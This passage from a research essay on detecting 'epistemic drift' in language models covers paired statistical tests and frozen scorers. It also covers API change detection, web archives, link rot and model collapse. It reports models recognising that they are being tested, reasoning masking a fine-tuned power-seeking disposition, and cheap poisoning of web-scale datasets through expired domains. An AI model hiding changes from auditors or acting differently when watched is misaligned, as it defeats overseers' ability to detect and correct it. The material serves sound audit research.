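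The table gives the main results for the resource questions. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
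| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Kaplan also assessed how strong the evidence was for each finding of "no change." With reasoning on, the test would usually have detected a change of about 3 points, and the data were compatible with a difference of at most 2.9 points between the 75% copy and its reference. That is good evidence of little change in that setting. The 25% copy with reasoning off also showed no statistically significant change, but its data were compatible with a drop of as much as 9.2 points, so the result is very weak evidence that the copy had not changed. Reporting both only as "not significant" would have hidden this difference.

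An average over many subjects can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful copy's overall score moved by only 2.6 points, within the noise, although its score on the resource questions fell by about 18 points. A drift audit should therefore report medicine, history and politics separately. It should also set a stricter threshold for each subject, because testing more subjects makes it more likely that one will appear to change by chance.

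Kaplan calculated the bounds on undetected change after seeing the results. Kaplan (2026) used a stronger method in an earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, choosing 0.3 points on a seven-point scale as the smallest difference of interest before running the experiment. Choosing the difference in advance prevents an analyst from picking a bound that the data happen to meet.

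In the earlier study, Kaplan included a way of generating text that should, by mathematical proof, produce the same distribution of answers as the unmodified model. During development, this check exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality. A restored model needs a similar check, because a restoration error could be mistaken for drift. The obvious one is to compare its answers with those saved while it was in service.

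Kaplan tested the method on dispositions, not on factual or interpretive claims. The pairing, the null test and the error bounds should carry over because they don't depend on the subject. Scoring is harder because Kaplan could choose questions with one aligned answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute, while a contested historical claim has no such answer. An analyst would have to sort replies by position (asserts the claim, denies it, calls it disputed, declines to answer) and count the movement between positions. The known doses would also need a new version, which a researcher could create by training copies of the old model on varying proportions of articles arguing one side of a question. Testing those copies would show how strong a slant must be for the battery to detect it.

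### A worked example

Suppose the battery has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each model answers each question once. The answer changes from no in the old model to yes in the new one on 120 questions, and from yes to no on 70. The other 810 answers stay the same.

Write $b$ for the 120 changes towards yes, $c$ for the 70 towards no and $N$ for the number of questions. The net shift is the difference between the two kinds of change, and the gross change is their sum:

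$$\text{net} = \frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{120-70}{1000} = 5\%, \qquad \text{gross} = \frac{b+c}{N} = \frac{190}{1000} = 19\%$$

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given a somewhat different net shift. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the formula for this uncertainty when both models answer the same questions. With $P_b = b/N$ and $P_c = c/N$, the standard error is

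$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{P_b + P_c - (P_b - P_c)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 - 0.0025}{1000}} \approx 1.37\%$$

The 95% interval is the net shift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.3 to 7.7 points. McNemar's test (1947) leads to the same conclusion. It ignores the 810 unchanged answers and tests whether changes in the two directions are equally likely. If they were, a statistic $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ at least as large as the 13.2 found here would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

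Pairing the answers makes the estimate much more precise. If the analyst instead treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, and the old model had said yes to half the questions, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 9.4 points.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the battery consists of 200 questions in five wordings each, answers to different wordings of the same question will tend to be correlated, and the true interval will be wider. In Kaplan's data, this effect multiplied the variance by up to three. If the variance tripled in the example, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 9.6 points.

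Now suppose the analyst runs the old model again and 93 of its 1,000 answers differ from its first run. This second run is the null test, and it shows 9.3% noise. Noise on this scale is realistic. In the earlier of Kaplan's two studies, an unmodified model got the same result, solved or failed, in both runs on only 31 of 40 problems.

If the 93 differences have no preferred direction, two runs of the old model will usually have a net difference of less than 1.9 points, so a shift of 5 points is much larger than noise would usually produce. The gross change of 19% is only about twice the noise, so it would be wrong to say that the model had changed its answer to 190 questions, because many of those answers would have differed between two runs of the same model.

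Suppose the old model has a probability $p$ of answering yes to a given question, and the new model has a probability $q$. Two runs of the old model disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, two runs of the new one with probability $2q(1-q)$, and one run of each with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between models, and averaging over all questions, leaves

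$$D_{\text{old,new}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{old,old}} + D_{\text{new,new}}\right) = \text{average of } (p-q)^2$$

If the new model also disagrees with itself 9.3% of the time, the remainder is 9.7%. That could mean the answer reversed completely on 97 questions, or that the chance of a yes moved from 15% to 85%, or the other way, on about 200. Single runs can't distinguish these cases, so the procedure requires several answers to each question.

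The example also shows how a net score can hide change. If 95 answers had moved in each direction, the net shift would have been zero, but the gross change would still have been 19%. This happens often in practice. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed version. The typical share of individual results that changed was about five times the typical change in the overall score. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right than the original did. Some of these differences are noise, since Kübler and colleagues found that results also flip when nobody has changed the model.

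Failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equivalent, and showing equivalence takes more questions. In a formula that Singh applies, the number needed to show that two models agree to within a margin $m$, with the usual error rates, is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\text{gross change}}}{m}\right)^2$$

With a gross change of 19% and a margin of 2 points, $n$ is about 2,940 questions. The formula assumes that the true net difference is zero, and any real difference raises $n$. A battery of 1,000 questions could detect a shift of 5 points but could not establish that the models agreed to within 2 points.

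Kübler and colleagues recommend saving money by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to flip, because those questions provide almost no information about whether a model has changed. This advice is better suited to detecting drift quickly than to a full audit, because a test made only of unstable questions would exaggerate the share of answers that had changed across a whole subject.

### Later knowledge or drift?

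To explain the 190 changed answers, an analyst should first ask those questions again. The analyst chose them because the two models disagreed, so some of the disagreements will be due to chance and will disappear in new runs. The most common innocent explanation for the rest is probably that the newer model was trained on later text.

Testers can reduce this problem by asking only about events that ended well before the older model's cutoff, so that both models had a chance to learn the answer. A margin of about a year is sensible because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, and the older model will have seen only the first reports of anything close to its cutoff. The newer model's corpus will still contain new writing about old events. If a journal retracted a 2015 drug trial in 2025, for example, the newer model would be right to change its answer, so the dated log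 of evidence is still necessary.

Another way is to give both models the same documents, such as the trial reports and guidelines available on a certain date, and ask what those documents support. If the disagreement disappears, it probably came from differences in the information the models had. If it persists, the models are interpreting the same evidence differently, which is much closer to epistemic drift.

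Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran a similar test on models that score research proposals. They gave successive versions of two model families, Qwen and Gemma, the same facts about each proposal. The facts barely narrowed the gap between old and new scores, and the data ruled out an effect larger than about a seventh of a standard deviation. Irrelevant facts changed the scores about as much as relevant ones. The task was grading, so the result may not hold for factual questions, but it is a good reason to include irrelevant documents as a control. If they narrow the disagreement as much as relevant ones do, the narrowing comes from the extra text rather than the evidence in it.

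For facts that change on a known date, an analyst can be more exact. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* took dated histories from Wikidata for 1,342 facts, such as who leads a government or coaches a team, and checked each wrong answer against the list of past holders. Llama 2, whose cutoff the paper puts at September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, which explains the mistake. Asked who was coaching the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same model named Thomas Tuchel. He had left before the cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't explain that mistake.

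With access to the weights, the same team also used a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since its cutoff. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.93. Methods based on how confident or consistent the model was scored between 0.49 and 0.56, about the same as guessing, so an auditor can't assume that a confident answer is current. In a simulation where only a fifth of the answers could be checked, the classifier found 63% of the outdated facts. That would help an analyst decide which changed answers to look up first, but it would not help with contested claims, because the method relies on a record that names one correct holder at each date.

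### Freezing the scorer

A set of open-ended questions can produce thousands of answers, and most researchers now use another model to score them. If the provider updates the scoring model between the old test and the new one, the scores can change even if the answers have not.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had several versions of Claude Opus review the same submissions to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, and no paper moved from unacceptable to acceptable. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap. The two versions still ranked papers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.73 in a smaller sample, so most of the change was in the threshold for acceptance. Because the papers were the same,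 this shift is a candidate for epistemic drift. It would also invalidate comparisons between years for anyone using Opus to score papers.

Correcting for severity does not always work. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, but its scores varied too little for any adjustment to recover the differences between proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest testing any new scorer on about 200 calls with known items before relying on it.

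The simplest precaution is to archive the scorer as well. If it is an open-weight model, the custodian can store its weights beside the models under test and use it to score all the replies together. The software around the scorer needs to be frozen too. In one small experiment, Singh changed only the rule that extracted the final answer from a model's existing output on a maths test, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Keeping every raw reply also lets a later researcher with a better scorer rescore old and new answers alike.

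A frozen scorer's biases cancel only if they affect both versions of a model equally. Kaplan is therefore only partly right to argue that the scorer doesn't have to be perfect or more capable than the model under test because its biases cancel when it marks both versions. If the scorer is too lenient towards long replies and the newer model writes longer ones, the bias will raise the newer model's scores but not the older model's. A null test won't reveal the problem, since it compares two runs of one model, which have the same style.

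Guo's experiments suggest that the wording of a reply can bias the model judging it. A third model read critiques by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 with all ratings removed. The share of papers it would have accepted was 35 percentage points lower when it read the Opus 5.5 critiques. When Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language that kept each technical point, the gap shrank to 24 points, so roughly a third of the effect came from the wording. An analyst can reduce this bias by extracting the claims from each reply, and how firmly the model states them, before scoring.

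Sometimes the analyst can't freeze the scorer, for instance because only a hosted model is good enough. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current scorer regularly re-mark a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The items and labels never change, so only a change in the scorer can alter how far its marks differ from the labels. Li detected a real change of scorer, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 runs.

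Li also found that rerunning an ordinary significance test after each new observation, a common way of monitoring scorers, raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. A researcher can use the ordinary test to compare two archived models once, but needs a method designed for repeated checks if the audit is repeated every week.

### Leaked questions, recognisable tests and reasoning

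A test battery published in 2024 may be in a 2026 model's training corpus but not in a 2023 model's. The newer model could then give better answers because it has seen the questions. Guo found clear signs of this kind of memory. Given only the titles of papers the conference had already decided on, Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 and was right every time. Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 of the decided papers and accepted all of them, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected.

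Guo's remedy was to test models on papers still under review, whose outcome nobody yet knew. A drift test can't rely entirely on new events, because the old model won't know about them. But an archive can keep some of its questions secret, and researchers with a working copy of the old model can write new questions about old subjects as needed. Questions are harder to keep secret with hosted models, because they all pass through the provider's computers.

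Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan had two models rate how likely the test prompts were to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average was 6 out of 7. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since answers to the prompts that looked most like tests changed no more or less than answers to the others. In one group of runs, 75% of the reasoning mentioned being under test, yet the group showed no drift. Kaplan did not study models that hide a change on purpose, and this evidence can't rule that out. To test factual claims, an analyst could word the questions as real users would and mix them with ordinary requests.

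The reasoning setting affects results more than many of the changes an auditor would be looking for. Kaplan let the 75% copy of Qwen reason for different lengths before answering. Without reasoning, its share of aligned answers on the resource questions was 21 points below the reference. After 256 tokens, or a few sentences, of its own reasoning, the gap was about 5 points. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the change, though this result is less certain.

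Kaplan's training examples contained no reasoning, which may be why the change showed up mainly in direct answers. If an auditor compares a 2023 model that answers immediately with a 2026 model that reasons first, the difference will reflect both the newer training and the reasoning. The auditor can separate the two effects by running the newer model with and without reasoning, where the provider allows it.

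### What outsiders can detect without the weights

Most people who want to check a hosted model have access only to its outputs, but they can still detect that something has changed, often very cheaply.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares collections of text by features such as word count, emotional tone and predictability, using a standard statistical test of whether two samples have the same distribution. For each of five OpenAI models, the test correctly found no difference between two halves of the model's text. It also found a difference between text from the now-retired text-davinci-003 and text from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, OpenAI's recommended replacement. Anyone who saved enough of the old model's text could still make this comparison, though it would show only whether the style had changed.

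Other methods examine a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to hosted models every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody changes the model, because providers spread requests over different machines and process them in varying batches. The researchers therefore compared averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training.

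They monitored 189 access points at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same wherever they run because the weights are published. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it works only where the provider discloses probabilities, which was true of 23% of the access points the team could reach on OpenRouter.

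In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected model changes without needing token probabilities. They searched for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely. With the temperature at its lowest setting, a tiny change in the model alters which token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only outputs.

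A one-letter prompt can't show what a model presents as true, so a monitor that relies on one might not distinguish a serious slant introduced by the provider from a harmless hardware upgrade. The monitor can still serve as an alarm for drift. When it detects a change, researchers can run the full battery of tests and date the change approximately, which makes its cause easier to find.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares a hosted model's replies with those of an authentic copy running on the auditor's own computer. If the two are the same model, a hosted reply should be equally likely to rank anywhere among a set of local replies. The prompts need not look like a test, so a provider would find it hard to spot the auditor and serve the genuine model only to them. Before a model is retired, its custodian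 could use the same test to check whether a restored copy matches the version still in service.

Researchers can also use the weights to examine the model's internals. In Kaplan's study, an internal measure associated with power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful training. In the copy of Qwen whose training was 75% harmful, the measure had moved through 71% of its full range, although the copy's answers with reasoning on looked almost normal. But training on correct medical advice alone moved the measure about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers less aligned, so an auditor who relied on the measure would have raised an alarm over a harmless change.

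## What can preserved text show that a preserved model cannot?

Training blends a model's sources together, so it is hard to trace an answer back to them from the weights. Suppose 900 documents in a training corpus say that the atomic bombings ended the war with Japan and 100 dispute it. A base model trained on that corpus will usually continue a sentence about the bombings with the majority view. It might well do the same if the 900 documents were copies of one article, and the weights contain no list of authors or dates to distinguish the two cases.

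No one could rebuild the documents from the weights either. A model retains only some of its training text and can reproduce even less (Harvard Library Innovation Lab, 2024).

With the corpus, a researcher can search for a claim, count the documents that make it, see who published them and find the earliest copy. If a crawler saved a page in March 2021, the text existed by then, whatever date the publisher puts on it now. A model's knowledge cutoff, by contrast, gives only one date for the whole corpus.

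Even the corpus can't show which documents influenced an answer most. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, comes closest. It finds passages in the training data that match an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models word for word. A match shows that those words were in the training data, but the model might have given the same answer without that document.

### Crawls, training corpora and lists of addresses

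The best evidence of what was on the web at a given time is a raw crawl, a dated copy of whatever web servers sent to an automated visitor. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has published crawls since 2008, and many developers build their training corpora from them. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, puts the collection at over 100 billion pages, in archives of about 75 terabytes each. Because comparing several archives takes so many resources, Thompson added the "last modified" time that servers report for each page to the much smaller index, which is under 200 gigabytes. Researchers can then study pages of different ages within one archive, but they depend on servers to report the modification times accurately, whereas the crawler records the capture time itself.

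A filtered training corpus is better evidence of what a model could have learned, provided the developer has disclosed which corpus it used, but worse evidence of what people were writing. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes C4, a popular corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl. Its creators dropped every document containing any word on a list of "bad words", so if C4 has few pages on sexual health, the filter may be the reason. Filters for "quality" can also discard more writing by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas. Most corpora come with little or no information about where each document came from, although a corpus may hold the only surviving copy of a page that its owner has since edited or deleted.

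Some projects keep only a list of web addresses. OpenAI never released WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2, but it described how it chose the pages (those linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points), and other researchers followed that method to build a substitute, OpenWebText. A list shows which pages someone selected but not what they contained, and anyone who follows the links later gets the current text. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) checked web pages cited in scholarly papers and found that the content had changed for over 75% of references.

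A web address can also change owners. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset distributed as a list of links. If the list's compiler also publishes a hash of each file, later users can at least detect substituted files.

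### How much of the web survives?

In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that about a quarter of the web pages it had sampled from 2013 to 2023 no longer worked, a loss known as link rot. Pew shared its 5.4 million addresses with the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine lets anyone look up old copies of web pages. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam reports that the Wayback Machine had copies of 72% of them, including 16% of the total that no longer worked on the live web. About 10% were dead and had no copy there. Another 18% were still live but also had no copy there, so they would disappear if their owners took them down.

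Older pages were less well preserved. Of the general web pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of only 38% of those, so nearly a quarter of that year's sample was missing from both the live web and the Wayback Machine. Some of the missing text may still exist, because Pew drew its general sample from Common Crawl, and Alam did not check other archives. The sampling also makes the last three years look almost perfectly preserved, because the Wayback Machine has been importing recent Common Crawl data.

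Estimates of link rot vary widely. In *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024) point out that Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, found 66% of links from 2013 dead, while Pew found 38%. They attribute the gap to the choice of sample. A sample drawn from an archive also leaves out every page that no crawler found. Crawlers tend to miss pages behind logins and paywalls, pages that depend heavily on scripts, and sites that block bots. Finding no trace of a claim in a 2015 archive is therefore weak evidence that nobody was making it.

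### Pages that never existed

The Wayback Machine assembles an old page from separately stored files when someone opens it. If a file is missing for that date, it uses the copy nearest in time, whether earlier or later, so the assembled page may be one that nobody ever saw.

Weigle, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*, found a serious mismatch in archived copies of CNN's front page. From April 2015, CNN's server sent a skeleton page, and the reader's browser fetched most of the stories separately. The archive's usual crawler did not run the scripts that fetched them, so the stories in an archived copy often came from a different day than the page. Between 24 April 2015 and 21 July 2016, almost 15,000 captures combined a page with secondary stories from more than two days before or after it, with gaps of up to 90 days. In a sample of 600 captures spanning about ten months,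 45 had the same lead headline. CNN's front page had no prominent date, so a historian could easily have concluded that the network led with one story for most of a year.

An earlier study, *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), found that at most 17.9% of archived pages were both complete and made of files that had belonged together. That figure overstates the problem for anyone interested only in text, because a page missing just a logo counts as incomplete. *Not All Mementos Are Created Equal* (Brunelle, Kelly and colleagues, 2014) similarly proposed weighting missing files by their importance. A claim in the main text of a simple page is fairly safe, but a headline on a page assembled by scripts needs checking against the capture time of the file that contains it. Crawlers that run a full browser mostly avoid the problem, though they are much slower.

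Outsiders also find it hard to prove that an archived page hasn't changed. The standard method is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, opened 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days, hashed everything that loaded, and got more than one hash for 88.45% of the pages. Scripts, banners and newly added copies of images had altered the display without anyone tampering with the page. A custodian can hash the stored files instead, but most web archives don't let the public download those. Common Crawl does, so its copies are easier to check.

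Captures can also disappear from view. In 2018 the American broadcaster Joy-Ann Reid disputed the authenticity of old posts from her blog in the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive said it found no sign of hacking and declined a request to take the captures down. According to the Archive, someone then added a file to the live blog excluding its crawler, and its software automatically hid the old captures. A gap in an archive may therefore mean that no crawler visited, that a crawler failed or that someone later removed access.

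### Telling meaningful changes from trivial ones

Two captures of the same page nearly always differ, mostly in their menus, dates or advertisements. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual first steps in comparing them. The researchers followed each AI company's privacy policy when its web address changed. OpenAI's policy, for instance, had moved to another directory and would otherwise have seemed to disappear. They discarded failed downloads, kept only the earliest copy of each distinct version, and then labelled 3,463 edits.

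A researcher can date an edit by binary search, as inkdroid's *Memento Bisect* (2023) proposes. The researcher opens the middle capture, checks whether the phrase is there, and repeats with the half in which it must have changed. This takes about ten checks for 1,000 captures, but it can give a wrong date if the phrase came and went several times.

Judging which changes matter is harder. The Wayback Machine's "Changes" feature colours its calendar by the amount of altered text, so a redesign stands out more than the deletion of the word "not". WS-DL's *A Glimpse into How AI Tools Can Enhance the Way We Study* (2026), by a member of Old Dominion University's web-archiving group, says nobody has yet published a large set of archived changes labelled by significance, so automatic methods are hard to train or test. WS-DL's *Can LLMs Detect and Analyze Changes in Webpages?* (2025) reports a small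 trial in which GPT-4o described real changes on 24 of 30 federal pages about climate. On the other six, the system did not retrieve the right passages or could not process the files. The trial did not measure how many changes GPT-4o missed, so it supports using a model to suggest where to look, with a person making the comparison.

### One claim in dated captures

In December 2025, reporters and researchers used archived copies of web pages to show that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had changed its account of why the climate is warming. Chemnick (2025) compared several pages with copies archived in October in *EPA erases references to human-caused climate change from websites*. EDGI, a group that monitors federal websites, added copies archived in early December in *EPA Scrubs Information About Climate Change Indicators and Impacts*.

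| Date (2025) | EPA page | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Causes of climate change | Human and natural causes, with the emphasis on human emissions |
| 3 December | Climate impacts project | Still online |
| 5 December | Climate impacts project | Gone |
| 8 December | Causes of climate change | Natural causes only |
| 8 December | Basics of climate science | Still attributes most warming since the 1950s to people |

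The causes page changed between the captures of 8 October and 8 December. The sentence "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land" appears in the first capture but not the second. EDGI places the edit among the removals of early December, and the EPA did not answer Chemnick's question about the date.

The Associated Press compared the October text with the new page's opening sentences, which concern natural processes. According to Chemnick, the first of those sentences was already on the old page, at the head of the section on natural causes. On this evidence, the EPA mainly deleted text and left an existing section standing alone. A reader who saw only the comparison could take the opening as newly written. The page still includes the statement that "recent climate changes cannot be explained by natural causes alone", but it no longer gives any other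 cause.

An EPA spokesperson told Chemnick that the edits were routine and aligned the site with the president's priorities. The agency cited no new evidence, and the scientists the Associated Press interviewed, including the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the evidence for human causes was overwhelming. The change therefore fits the definition of epistemic drift in a source text. The finding applies to only part of the site, because the EPA did not change its page on basic climate science.

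Comparing a model trained before December 2025 with one trained after would probably not reveal any of this. The EPA's page is one of a great many documents on the subject, and both models would most likely still attribute the warming to human activity. If the newer model did answer differently, the captures would show that the EPA's page had changed first, but not that this change caused the different answer.

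### Text from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon began publishing large amounts of AI-written text. A page that a crawler saved before that date was very likely written by a person. John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who collects links to such text, compares it to low-background steel, made before nuclear tests began in 1945, which scientists value because it contains less radioactive contamination.

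Old text contains some machine writing. Spammers were generating pages automatically long before 2022, and developers could use GPT-3 from 2020. When Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021, they found patents that had been machine-translated into English. But early text contains a much lower proportion of machine writing than recent text, and none of it comes from the current generation of chatbots.

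Estimates of AI writing since then depend on what researchers count. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the marketing firm Graphite, examined 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector Surfer attributed more than half of the text to AI. The share of AI-generated articles rose quickly after ChatGPT's release, passed 50% in November 2024 and then levelled off at around half. Ahrefs, using its own detector, found some AI text on 74% of 900,000 new pages from April 2025, but classified only 2.5% of pages as purely AI. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) found less AI writing in American newspapers. They ran 186,000 articles from that summer through the detector Pangram and estimated that about 9% were at least partly written by AI.

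Graphite needed old text to measure its detector's errors. Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had GPT-4o write. Both rates allow a correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - 0.042}{1 - 0.042 - 0.006}$$

Correcting for the detector's errors lowers a 50% flag rate only to 48%, but it lowers a 10% rate to 6%, so an analyst looking for the beginning of the trend could mistake errors for AI writing. The miss rate is probably too low, since it comes from unedited output by one model, and publishers use many models and edit the output. Pangram seems more accurate. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that both its error rates were close to zero on medium and long passages. Still, no detector can date a text or prove who wrote it, whereas text captured in 2021 can't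 have been written by any later model.

### Does AI text ruin later models?

People also want early text because they fear model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models become steadily worse. The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

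A bell curve shows how this can happen. Suppose each generation draws $n$ numbers from the last generation's curve and fits a new curve to them by the standard method of maximum likelihood. A finite sample tends to miss the extremes, so the spread shrinks a little each time. After $t$ generations, the expected variance is

$$E[\sigma_t^2] = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 100 numbers per generation, the variance halves in about 69 generations. In a language model, the extremes correspond to rare words, unusual facts and minority opinions. If collapse did occur on the web, contested historical claims might be lost early.

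The result depends on throwing the human text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, adding each new batch of synthetic data to everything that came before. For linear regression, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so it adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The total after $t$ generations is proportional to

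$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times its starting level when new data replaces the old, and about 1.55 times when new data is added to the old. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern.

Developers can't train on all the text that accumulates, so Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), let the pool of text grow but trained each generation on a fixed-size sample from it. The models got worse slowly, without the sudden breakdown that occurred when new text replaced the old. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, has a more pessimistic result. In its mathematical setting, one synthetic example in a thousand can be enough to stop a model improving as its training set grows. This is a weaker kind of failure, because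 the model stops improving but doesn't start producing nonsense.

Larger tests suggest that the type of synthetic text also matters. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models. With large training sets, a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same predictive accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. Models trained only on AI-written textbooks did noticeably worse. These experiments covered a single round of training and measured how well models predict text, so a model could score well while losing some minority views.

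On present evidence, the web's growing share of AI text doesn't make model collapse inevitable. But the reassuring results all depend on still having human text to mix in, which is a good reason to preserve it.

### Publishers, archives and AI training

Publishers have begun to restrict web archives for fear that AI companies will use them to get articles without paying. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found 241 news sites that disallowed at least one of the archive's crawlers in January 2026 and 382 in May. Of the sites found in May, 342 were local, and 93% were in the United States. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because by May the reporters had checked more sites and added crawlers to their list. Some of the blocks may have no effect, since the archive says it doesn't use one of the blocked crawlers.

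Robert Hahn, the *Guardian*'s head of business affairs, worries most about the Internet Archive's API. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* quotes him calling it "an obvious place" for AI companies to plug in their machines. The newspaper has limited the archive's access but not blocked it completely, and Hahn considers the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its contents are less well structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The *New York Times* and several other publishers are also suing AI companies over the use of their work.

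In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Wayback Machine director Mark Graham calls the publishers' concerns understandable but unfounded. The archive limits download rates and watches for scraping, and Graham argues that blocking it will make history easier to rewrite. No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, though a publisher would find it hard to detect copying from someone else's server. The loss from blocking is more certain, because newspapers edit and delete stories after publication, sometimes without notice, and the digital-rights group EFF points out that an archived page is often the only reliable record of the original.

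Common Crawl, by contrast, supplies text in bulk, and AI developers train on it. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that its crawler collected the full text of articles that publishers meant to put behind paywalls. Publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove their work, and Reisner found articles still in its files after it had told the publishers that removal was under way. Its public search tool also showed no captures for some sites that were in the files. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the file format was meant to be unchangeable. The organisation denied misleading publishers and said that its crawler doesn't log in to sites or get around paywalls.

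Researchers need to know exactly what Common Crawl has removed and when, whatever the law requires of it. If a deletion goes unrecorded, two people using "the April 2019 crawl" might have different text. A search tool that hides captured pages could also make an outlet seem absent from a crawl that includes it.

Blocking also creates a false signal of drift. If hundreds of local newspapers appear in a 2022 crawl but not in a 2027 one, the mix of claims will change even if the remaining sites publish the same things as before. An analyst can reduce this error by comparing only sites that appear in both crawls, then checking which kinds of publisher have dropped out.

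## Can a lost baseline be rebuilt?

Nobody outside OpenAI can ask the original GPT-3 a new question, so an analyst who wants a baseline from 2020 has to use a substitute. Depending on what the analyst wants to know, a suitable substitute might be answers saved while the model was in service, an open-weight model of about the same age, or a new model trained only on text from before a chosen date.

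| Question about drift | Saved answers | Open-weight stand-in | Model trained on dated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has this product's answer changed? | Yes, if someone asked at the time | No | No |
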